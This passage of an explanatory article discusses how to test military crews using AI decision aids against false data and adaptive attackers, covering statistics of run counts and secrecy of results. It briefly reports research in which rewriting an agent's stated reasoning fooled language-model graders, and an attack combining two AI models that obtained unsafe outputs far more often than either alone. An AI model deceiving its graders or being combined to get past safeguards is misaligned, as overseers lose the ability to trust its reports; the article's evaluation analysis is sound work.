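To measure recovery, the directors would withdraw the anonymous post halfway through the run and observe what still depended on it. Software may mark the affected reports immediately while an agent keeps using the claim from memory. Richard and colleagues cite research in which outdated and corrected memories coexisted and the agent could not tell which to rely on.

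Fixed scripts make the runs comparable, but a real enemy doesn't follow a script. A second phase should therefore let a team of attackers watch the crews and change tactics. The attackers should also try to use the defences against the cell, for instance by provoking one hold after another.

People should judge the results using the directors' record of what happened. Some developers use a language model to grade an agent's work, but Richard and colleagues cite a study in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

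### Why separate tests can miss the danger

The harbour cell has 2 minutes of slack. If the delayed messages and the extra alerts each add 90 seconds to its response, the cell still acts in time when only one of them occurs. A command that tested the two separately would therefore pass both tests. When both occur, they add 3 minutes, and the response comes a minute late.

Pressures can also change how people work. An operator with a long queue may stop comparing the radar with the broadcast position, which is the check that would have exposed the false data. Suppose crews act wrongly in 2 per cent of runs with no attack, 10 per cent with false data, 4 per cent with extra alerts and 30 per cent with both. If the two effects simply added up, the last figure would be 2 + 8 + 2 = 12 per cent. The interaction is the difference:

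30 − 10 − 4 + 2 = 18 percentage points.

These rates are invented, and the interaction could have the opposite effect. A sudden burst of alerts might make a crew suspicious and help it spot the false position. Some laboratory evidence suggests that combinations can be worse than their parts. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who used two AI models together obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time, although each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment included no human operators.

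Detecting interactions takes many runs. With the invented rates, a standard calculation gives about 87 runs in each of four combinations, or 348 in all, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 18-point effect at the 5 per cent significance level. A crew doing six runs a day would need 58 days. Several crews could share the work, but runs by the same crew resemble each other, so more than 348 would be needed. Testing all eight combinations, with and without the defences, would take longer still.

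A short exercise with no errors can give too much reassurance. If a crew completes 20 runs without a wrong action, its true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, because a crew with that rate would do this about one time in twenty. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without a wrong action.

Crews in an exercise also know that an attack is likely. On an ordinary watch, perhaps one contact in a thousand is hostile, and no exercise can include 999 harmless boats for every attack. Long quiet periods during exercises would help. So would occasional surprise tests during normal duty, provided that a supervisor who knows about the test can stop any real response.

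### What outsiders cannot learn

Public accounts of exercises tend to report speed. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) reports that an American officer at the 2026 African Lion exercise in Morocco said a decision made with Maven took three minutes, when it might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. The account gives no error rate and mentions no attempt to deceive the staff, so it covers only one of the five measures, and for a single decision.

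There are good reasons to keep test results secret. A table showing which attack most often fooled a crew would help an enemy, and DARPA expects some of SABER's work to be classified as secret. But when results are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a command passed its tests, failed them or never held any. They also can't check whether it reported only its best exercise, or whether a claimed success is based on 20 runs or 300.

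A military could, at little risk, publish the number of crews and runs, whether the pressures were combined, and whether the attackers were free to adapt. Knowing that 12 crews had completed 348 runs would help an enemy very little. Independent experts with security clearances could check the figures that have to stay secret.
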